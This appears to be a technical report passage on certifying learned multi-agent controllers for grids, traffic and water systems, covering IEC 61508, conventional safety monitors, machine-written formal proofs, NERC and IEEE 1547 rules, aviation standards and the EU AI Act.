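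An assessor expects to trace each safety requirement forward to the code and tests that fulfil it, and each piece of safety code back to a requirement. In a learned traffic signal controller, the minimum green time can be traced to the mask that enforces it, but the requirement not to block the previous intersection can be traced at best to a term in the reward, and no particular weight in the network implements it. The link from reward to requirement can be weak. In the platoon study, raising the penalty for unsafe states did not make the unshielded cars safe. Developers of ordinary software also keep the measures against different hazards separate so that they can test each one. TR 5469 warns that in a network, training data added to reduce one risk can disturb what the network learned about another.

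Engineers use coverage measures to check that tests have exercised the whole program. These measures are of little use for a neural network, because it runs the same multiplications for every input and a single test can execute nearly every line. A stricter measure might require tests that turn each ReLU unit on and off. A few dozen tests might do that for a collision avoidance network, but they would cover almost none of the possible combinations of on and off units.

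TR 5469 suggests measuring the coverage of situations. For each hazard, the developers check that the test data include it, cover its reasonable variations, are large and diverse enough, and produce stable results under small changes. Situations multiply with the number of agents, so if each of five agents can be in ten relevantly different situations, the team has 100,000 joint situations.

Another difficulty is independence. Engineers often duplicate a safety channel, such as a sensor and its computer, so that one can fail without harm. Suppose the store has two level sensors that each fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and technicians test and repair both once a year. The rate at which both happen to fail in the same year is about

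10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

But if a tenth of failures affect both sensors at once, perhaps because the same residue clogs them, these shared failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, 11 times as often as separate failures that happen to coincide. According to IEC, the third edition adds requirements on such common-cause failures to Part 2.

Agents in MARL often share one trained network. Every copy has the same errors, so adding a second copy gives no protection against them. Training two networks separately helps only partly, because errors in the simulator affect both. TR 5469 recommends diversity in development teams, problem formulations, training data, sensors, hardware and the type of AI. A voter can compare such networks only if they do the same job, but in most of these systems each agent controls a different piece of equipment.

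IEC 61508 also requires developers to justify their confidence in any tool, such as a compiler, that could put an error into the program or hide one. In a learned controller, the training software and the simulator determine every weight. TR 5469 notes that certified tools are difficult to obtain here because developers mostly use off-the-shelf software. It distinguishes TensorFlow, which is used for training, from TensorRT, which converts a trained model into a program to run. The report describes TensorRT as certified, but the certificate covers the conversion and not what the model learned. Network verifiers would also need scrutiny because of their rounding errors.

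Any modification calls for an impact analysis and renewed checks on the parts it affects. Retraining can alter every weight, so the whole policy counts as changed. The neighbouring agents learned to work with the old policy, so they may need checking too, and in the worst case the whole team has to be revalidated. TR 5469 advises developers to write a protocol for model changes in advance, including which events trigger a change.

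Dong and Cui's voltage controllers come closest to an exception, because their stability proof covers a range of gains. An assessor could approve the range once, but the restriction on learning in service would still apply if the gains were part of a safety function.

### Giving the safety function to a monitor

Developers usually avoid these difficulties by leaving the network out of the safety function and guarding it with a small conventional monitor. TR 5469 points towards this approach for reinforcement learning in particular, because developers often lack a reliable source of correct answers to test a policy against. One option it gives is a design that separates the risk from the policy.

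The simplest monitor limits the policy's output, but a limit tight enough to be safe in every state can leave the policy with almost no freedom. Output limits also work poorly for equipment that responds slowly. A better monitor takes the current state into account, for example through a barrier function. Let h be the room left in the store, 50 minus the volume, and let the monitor permit an action only if

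h(next) ≥ 0.8 × h(now)

for the highest possible inflow. At 40 litres, the volume may rise by at most 2 litres in the next step, and at 49 litres by at most 0.2. In the model, h never reaches zero, so the store never overflows. The check needs only a few lines of arithmetic, whatever the size of the network. TR 5469 notes that barriers of this kind tend to be conservative and do not steer the system back towards safer states, so they often serve as the trigger for a conventional [fallback controller](#).

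One way to claim the target of 10⁻⁷ overflows per hour with a monitor is to assume that the policy may do anything at any time. The monitor must then meet the whole target alone, so its dangerous failures must stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is SIL 3. This is demanding but familiar work, and the company can retrain the policy without affecting the claim.

The other is to take some credit for the policy. IEC 61508 lets developers claim a dangerous failure rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour for a controller that they don't treat as safety-related, and they need data to support it. Failure-free operation can supply this in 34 years, or in one year at 34 similar sites. A policy that causes a dangerous situation at that rate calls on the monitor about once in 11 years. The monitor may then fail on one demand in a hundred, because

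10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷.

Three hundred independent, realistic tests without a failure would support that figure. With 95% confidence in each of the two factors, the confidence in their product is only about 90%. The monitor now needs only SIL 2, but retraining the controller voids the credit that lowered the requirement. If the new policy would overfill the store once a month without the monitor, a monitor that mishandles one such situation in a hundred would let it overflow about once in eight years.

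The choice also affects how TR 5469 classifies the policy. A policy whose mistakes change how often the monitor must act belongs to level C, where class III technology has no accepted route. To argue for level D, developers would have to isolate the policy and design the monitor to handle anything the policy does. The first kind of claim supports that argument better.

With several agents, a monitor on each one protects only against hazards it can detect locally. The two inverters that made each other oscillate could each stay within their own limits throughout. A monitor for the pair needs measurements from both, so the communication link, with its own failure rate, becomes part of the safety function. Guarantees like those Brorholt and colleagues assign to production units remove the need for this link, but the safety case must then include a proof that the guarantees fit together.

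A safe state can also stop the system from doing its job. When the monitor closes the inlets at 40 litres, a unit with two outlets can run dry within about six seconds and cut off supply to the units below it. No integrity level limits how often a monitor may shut equipment down needlessly, because such a shutdown is not a dangerous failure. If losing supply is harmful, the hazard analysis has to list it as a separate hazard, which may require a second safety function that conflicts with the first.

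### Machine-written proofs

IEC 61508 has long listed formal proof among its techniques, but few developers could afford it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) argued that AI would change this. He reasoned that a language model can write nonsense without doing harm, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid step and the model tries again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) supports his view. It describes an October 2026 project with the verification company Theorem, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions.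 A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") lists some of the bugs found, including an image decoder bug that appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes.

A monitor is a far smaller program than most of these libraries, so proving it correct should now take little effort. The proofs also cover compiled code, the instructions that the processor executes. A developer who proves a monitor correct at that level no longer has to justify trusting the compiler, but does have to justify trusting the proof checker and the mathematical model of the processor.

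So far, the method covers single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a modelled Linux environment. A monitor also needs a stronger property than "does not crash". For the store, the property would be that whenever the reading is 40 litres or more, the program sends the close command within a fixed number of instructions.

It is also possible to prove what a program computes. kirancodes.me describes a compression library with a proof, written in the language Lean, that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always returns the original. In 105 million test runs designed to break the library, an AI agent found no memory errors in the proved code. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the agent did find two bugs outside the proved code, at least one of them in the runtime software the library depends on. Tolmach and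 Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification and model. For a monitor, that means establishing that 40 litres is the right threshold.

These advances don't extend to the network in the same way. TR 5469 describes formal proof as hardly possible for a whole AI application because the executable code is too large, but that reason is now much weaker. The code that runs a network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and a proof could show that it never crashes and correctly computes the output from the weights. But such a proof treats the weights as data, so if they produce a command to open an inlet at 49 litres, the verified program will open it. Ruling that out requires a closed-loop proof with a plant model, where the main difficulties are the number of cases and the growth of the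 bounds. Writing proofs faster does not remove these difficulties.

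## Grid, aviation and AI rules that apply to learned controllers

Developers mostly follow IEC 61508 by choice or because a customer requires it. Electricity and aviation also have their own rules, some legally binding, and the European Union has a general law on AI. The burden of proof falls on the utility for the North American high-voltage grid, on the manufacturer for an aircraft, and mainly on the supplier of the AI system under the EU law.

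### N-1 planning with a learned controller on the grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) administers mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Its planning standard, TPL-001, contains the N-1 criterion, which requires planners to simulate the loss of a single generator, line, transformer or similar component and show that the grid stays stable, the remaining equipment stays within its ratings and failures do not cascade. With narrow exceptions, planners may not meet these requirements by disconnecting customers beyond those cut off by the loss itself. Shedding 30% of the load, as Maiti and Dey's agent did in one test, could not be the planned response to such a loss.

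The simulations must include automatic controls that affect the result, and a learned controller would presumably be one of them. A planner can enter a tap changer's settings and predict fairly well how it will respond. A neural network can run in the same simulation, but it may respond very differently to two similar starting states, so one run per outage is weak evidence of how it will behave. The planner would need many more runs or a closed-loop proof. No such proof exists for a switching policy, and in de Mol and colleagues' simulations even the best controller lasted only a few days on average when lines went out one at a time.

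TPL-001 lists the loss of physical equipment and some failures of protection systems, but not the failure of a learned agent or of a link between two agents. A utility can therefore meet the N-1 criterion without testing either.

Another NERC standard, PRC-012, comes closer to the multi-agent problem. It covers remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined grid conditions and respond automatically, for example by tripping a generator. At least every five years, planning coordinators must check that each scheme avoids harmful interactions with other schemes and control systems, but the standard lets them choose the method. It is doubtful that the definition of a remedial action scheme covers a learned policy, which responds to whatever readings it receives and has no list of predetermined conditions.

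NERC has written about AI mainly in terms of how it could support reliability, as in *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a submission to the US Department of Energy. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a utility faces the same penalties for an AI system's decision as for an employee's. As of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry.

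### Why a secure controller can still be unsafe

The strictest duties in NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, which cover cybersecurity, depend on a 15-minute test that Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* reproduces. A system meets the test if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs for reliable operation. A policy that switches transmission lines every five minutes would almost certainly qualify, but a program that helps engineers plan next year's maintenance probably would not.

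The utility must control access to systems that qualify, manage changes to them and look for vulnerabilities in them. According to another post on Energy Central, almost all the CIP standards predate the recent growth of AI and neither permit nor forbid it.

Suppose a utility installs the multi-agent switching policy that survived close to 0% of its test run on the 118-bus grid. The utility keeps the weights on a locked server, lets only two engineers change them, logs every change and encrypts every command. It could pass a CIP audit, and its grid would probably still black out sooner than if it had no controller. The audit establishes that the commands come from the authorized policy, but not that they are good. Even the check that CIP-010 requires after a software change covers the security controls, not how the grid responds to the new software.

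Access and change controls help ensure that the policy in operation is the one the engineers analysed. Without them, an intruder could replace the weights, and a proof about the original weights would no longer apply. These controls don't help if an authorized sensor breaks and sends false readings.

Controllers that keep learning in operation fit these rules badly. Mondaq expects utilities to struggle to meet CIP duties when models change often or run with little human oversight. In the decentralized scheme that Ding and Pournaras recommend, agents keep blending their neighbours' weights into their own. If weights count as software, utilities could have to authorize and record each update.

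NERC is considering a parallel "100-series" of CIP standards, which Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes as more flexible and better suited to cloud services. The new series would change how utilities demonstrate security but would not add a test of control actions.

### Standard voltage curves and learned ones

NERC's rules mostly don't cover home solar inverters, because these connect to the distribution grid. IEEE 1547 covers them where states or utilities have adopted it. Its Volt-Var rule sets an inverter's reactive power according to voltage, following straight lines between four points. With the usual default settings, an inverter injects reactive power equal to 44% of its rating when the voltage is at or below 92% of normal, and absorbs the same amount at or above 108%. Between 98% and 102%, it neither injects nor absorbs any.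 Utilities can move the points within set limits.

The manufacturer has a laboratory test a sample of each inverter model. The test shows that one inverter follows its curve, which current methods can easily establish, but it does not show that a street full of such inverters is stable.

The two-inverter example from the voltage section shows the difference. If each inverter has a rating of 0.2 in the units used there, its output changes by 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.088 as the voltage changes by 0.06 on the sloping part of the default curve. The slope is about −1.5, as in the example, where the voltages oscillated if both inverters went straight to their targets.

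IEEE 1547 also sets a response time, the time an inverter takes to complete 90% of a change, which is 5 seconds by default. If the inverters measure once a second, each step then covers about 37% of the distance to the target, since 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.1. That fraction is well below 0.84, the largest step for which the monotonicity theorem guarantees stability in that example, so the voltages settle. But a utility may set the response time as low as 1 second. Each step then covers 90% of the distance, which is above the theorem's limit and just below the true limit of 0.92. The deviations still shrink, but by only a few percent per step. If a reconfiguration doubled the line's electrical length, the deviations would roughly double at every step, even though both inverters would still comply with the standard.

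A learned policy that uses only the inverter's own voltage, like the 2022 design by Yuan and colleagues, is also a decreasing curve made of straight lines, but it may have many more bends. An engineer could approximate it with four points and enter those as ordinary settings. The inverter would then never run a neural network, and the existing laboratory test would still apply, though performance might be slightly worse.

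This does not work for policies that use neighbours' readings, because such a policy can give different outputs at the same local voltage, which no single curve can do. A central computer could still send each inverter a fixed reactive-power target, using a mode included in IEEE 1547. The laboratory test would then show that the inverter carries out its instructions, but it would not test the policy that produces them.

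This is an unusual case where a regulator could write a requirement for the whole group of controllers that can be checked with existing mathematics. It would require every curve to be decreasing and every step size to stay below the monotonicity theorem's limit in each configuration the line might have. The guarantee would hold only in the linear grid model.

### AAIGF-E and voluntary assessment of AI on the grid

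Several people and organizations are trying to fill the gap between reliability standards and AI. Suhail Ahmad Rana, an independent researcher, proposed the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E) in April 2026. It has 111 controls in 11 risk domains, and Rana's *Research led AI governance for critical infrastructure* arranges the controls around seven activities: govern, design, implement, assure, monitor, respond and recover. The framework covers AI for load forecasting, contingency assessment, decision support and the coordination of distributed resources such as inverters, which is the use closest to multi-agent control.

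A control here is a measure that an organization must carry out and an auditor can check. Rana maps the controls to the CIP standards and several security and AI-management frameworks, and wants utilities to use the controls alongside their existing compliance work. A second paper uses the controls to look for gaps in CIP's coverage of AI. Rana dates that paper to May 2026 in *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*.

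AAIGF-E is a preprint, so no utility has to follow it. It could help establish who approved a policy, who monitors it and who acts when it fails. However, determining whether a team of inverters settles after a fault requires a plant model or a test. A governance control could require the utility to obtain that evidence, but the published descriptions of the framework give no recovery time or pass mark.

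A larger effort began in August 2026, when the electricity research institute EPRI (2026) announced SAFERai.power. The initiative is meant to produce a risk framework covering failure modes and levels of autonomy, templates for evidence from suppliers and utilities, and an open-source assessment tool. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the founding members include NERC, large utilities and the grid operators PJM and MISO. Their participation gives the initiative's methods a good chance of becoming common practice, but EPRI had not yet developed the tools when it announced them.

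### Aviation certification stops short of reinforcement learning

An aircraft manufacturer must convince an authority that equipment is safe before it enters service, and usually does so by following an accepted process standard. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have worked together on AI since 2019. They had aimed to publish their machine learning standard, ARP6983/ED-324, in June 2026, but in autumn 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

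SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, limits the first issue of the standard to supervised learning that takes place before the equipment enters service. Reinforcement learning is deferred to a second issue, so the first does not cover multi-agent reinforcement learning either. EUROCAE plans a separate report on the gaps for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

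Whether a network falls within the permitted techniques depends on how it was trained. The ACAS Xu networks could qualify because they were trained to imitate a table. A network with identical weights from reinforcement learning would not, although a verification tool would return the same result for both. A developer might therefore train a policy by reinforcement learning and then train a second network to imitate it, but an authority would probably still want evidence that the first policy was worth imitating.

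The draft's first issue also excludes functions above development assurance level C. Aviation assigns these levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. Level C covers failures that are serious but unlikely to kill anyone. A policy that alone prevents mid-air collisions would almost certainly need a higher level, so the ACAS Xu networks would probably fail this condition even though they meet the other.

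Within these limits, the developer must set requirements for performance and data quality, follow a controlled process and show that the model's errors stay within accepted thresholds. Statistical tests can provide part of the evidence. Aviation rules commonly allow a level C failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, so under the 3/n rule the developer would need about 300,000 failure-free hours in realistic, independent conditions. One-step proofs can add evidence about particular regions of the input space.

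The draft lets developers treat several models as a single "machine learning constituent". This helps with a product like ACAS Xu, which uses 45 networks on one aircraft. It is less clear how it would help with two aircraft from different manufacturers whose policies react to each other, since neither manufacturer controls the other's weights.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for rules on AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents it as aviation's response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, for systems that assist people (Level 1) or work together with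 them (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. The proposals are not binding until EASA and the EU institutions adopt final rules.

EASA also has a concept paper with guidance on the same two levels. A network that advises a remote pilot could fit Level 1, but an unmanned aircraft that makes its own avoidance turns without supervision would go beyond Level 2. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists advanced automation and a third issue of the concept paper in EASA's programme for 2024 to 2027.

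### Which infrastructure controllers the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists as high-risk the AI "safety components" used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. A learned controller in these sectors is therefore high-risk only if it counts as a safety component.

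The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed that definition in July. An AI system now qualifies if its provider, the company that supplies it, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

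The Act does not classify the controllers discussed so far by name. A plausible reading is:

| Controller | Purpose | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that sheds load to protect the frequency | Preventing damage | Safety component |
| Inverters that reduce losses and voltage deviations | Mostly efficiency | Depends on whether overvoltage could endanger people |
| Traffic signal policy behind a conflict monitor | Efficiency | Arguably not a safety component |
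| Cooling policy with a reliable backup | Saving energy | Arguably not a safety component |

In the last two rows, the conventional safeguard makes the policy's failure less dangerous and may also take the policy out of the high-risk class. In that case, the Act may impose no robustness duty on the policy, or on a hand-written monitor, which is not an AI system. If the policy causes gridlock across a city, it disrupts an essential service without necessarily endangering anyone in the Act's sense.

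An older recital supports the same reading. It describes safety components of infrastructure, such as water-pressure monitors, as systems that protect it but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Read literally, this would exclude a controller that the grid needs in normal operation. But recitals only guide interpretation, and the definition itself still covers components whose failure is dangerous.

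Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but the amended aviation law requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to a similar arrangement, with AI requirements due to apply by 2 August 2028. This may affect learned controllers in industrial plants.

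### "As resilient as possible"

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Backup plans and redundant equipment can help meet this requirement.

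The words "other systems" in Article 15 cover interactions between agents, at least in principle, such as two inverters destabilizing each other. But the article sets no time limit for recovery, no minimum level of service and no list of faults to survive. Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The provider of a traffic controller could choose average waiting time, for example, and pass without measuring whether queues block the previous intersection.

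Providers of infrastructure systems also assess themselves. Article 43 doesn't require an outside body for them, and the new list of codes for assessment bodies covers only biometrics among the uses in Annex III. (For products, the list does have a code for AI that learns from its environment, which seems to fit reinforcement learning.)

The Act is more permissive than aviation rules about learning in operation. Changes to a system do not trigger a new assessment if the provider planned and documented them at the first one. Dong and Cui's adjustable gains could meet this condition, since their stability proof covers the whole permitted range. An agent that accepts whatever weights its neighbours send would be harder to qualify, because the provider cannot describe the resulting policies in advance. The provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort the system's future inputs,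 as could happen when a traffic signal learns from queues that its own decisions caused.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses in Annex III, instead of the original 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the delay is meant to allow the necessary standards to be in place first.

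A provider that follows a harmonized standard can presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council still described the preparation of these standards as delayed. Without them, each provider has to argue for its own interpretation of "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible".

A company that puts the first unit of a controller on the market before December 2027 can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until the design changes significantly. The text is unclear on whether retraining the same network counts as a significant change. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, such as a city's traffic department, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

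### Recovery deadlines that bind operators or single devices

Measurable recovery requirements do exist in the electricity sector:

| Rule | Recovery requirement | Who or what must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| NERC BAL-002 | Restore the balance of supply and demand within 15 minutes of a large loss of generation | The balancing authority or reserve-sharing group |
| NERC TOP-001 | End any breach of the most critical operating limits within a set time, at most 30 minutes | The transmission operator |
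| IEEE 1547 | Restore at least 80% of earlier active current within 0.4 seconds after the voltage recovers | Each inverter |
| ARP6983/ED-324, draft | No figure in the committee's presentation | – |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "As resilient as possible", with no figure | Each high-risk AI system |

None of the rules examined here sets a measurable resilience requirement for several interacting learned controllers. The two NERC deadlines apply to the whole operation, including its human dispatchers and conventional reserves. An operator can meet them even if its learned controllers made the disturbance worse, as long as something else corrected it in time. The IEEE 1547 deadline applies to one inverter at a time, so ten inverters can each recover their output on time and then together push the voltage back out of range.

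A group requirement would have to add agents and communication links to the list of losses. For a distribution line, it might require all voltages to return to within 5% of normal within two minutes of losing any one line section, inverter or communication link, and to stay there for ten minutes. A utility could test this by simulating each of these losses. For decreasing local policies, the monotonicity theorem could also bound the settling time in the linear model, but it could not guarantee that the voltages settle within the 5% band.
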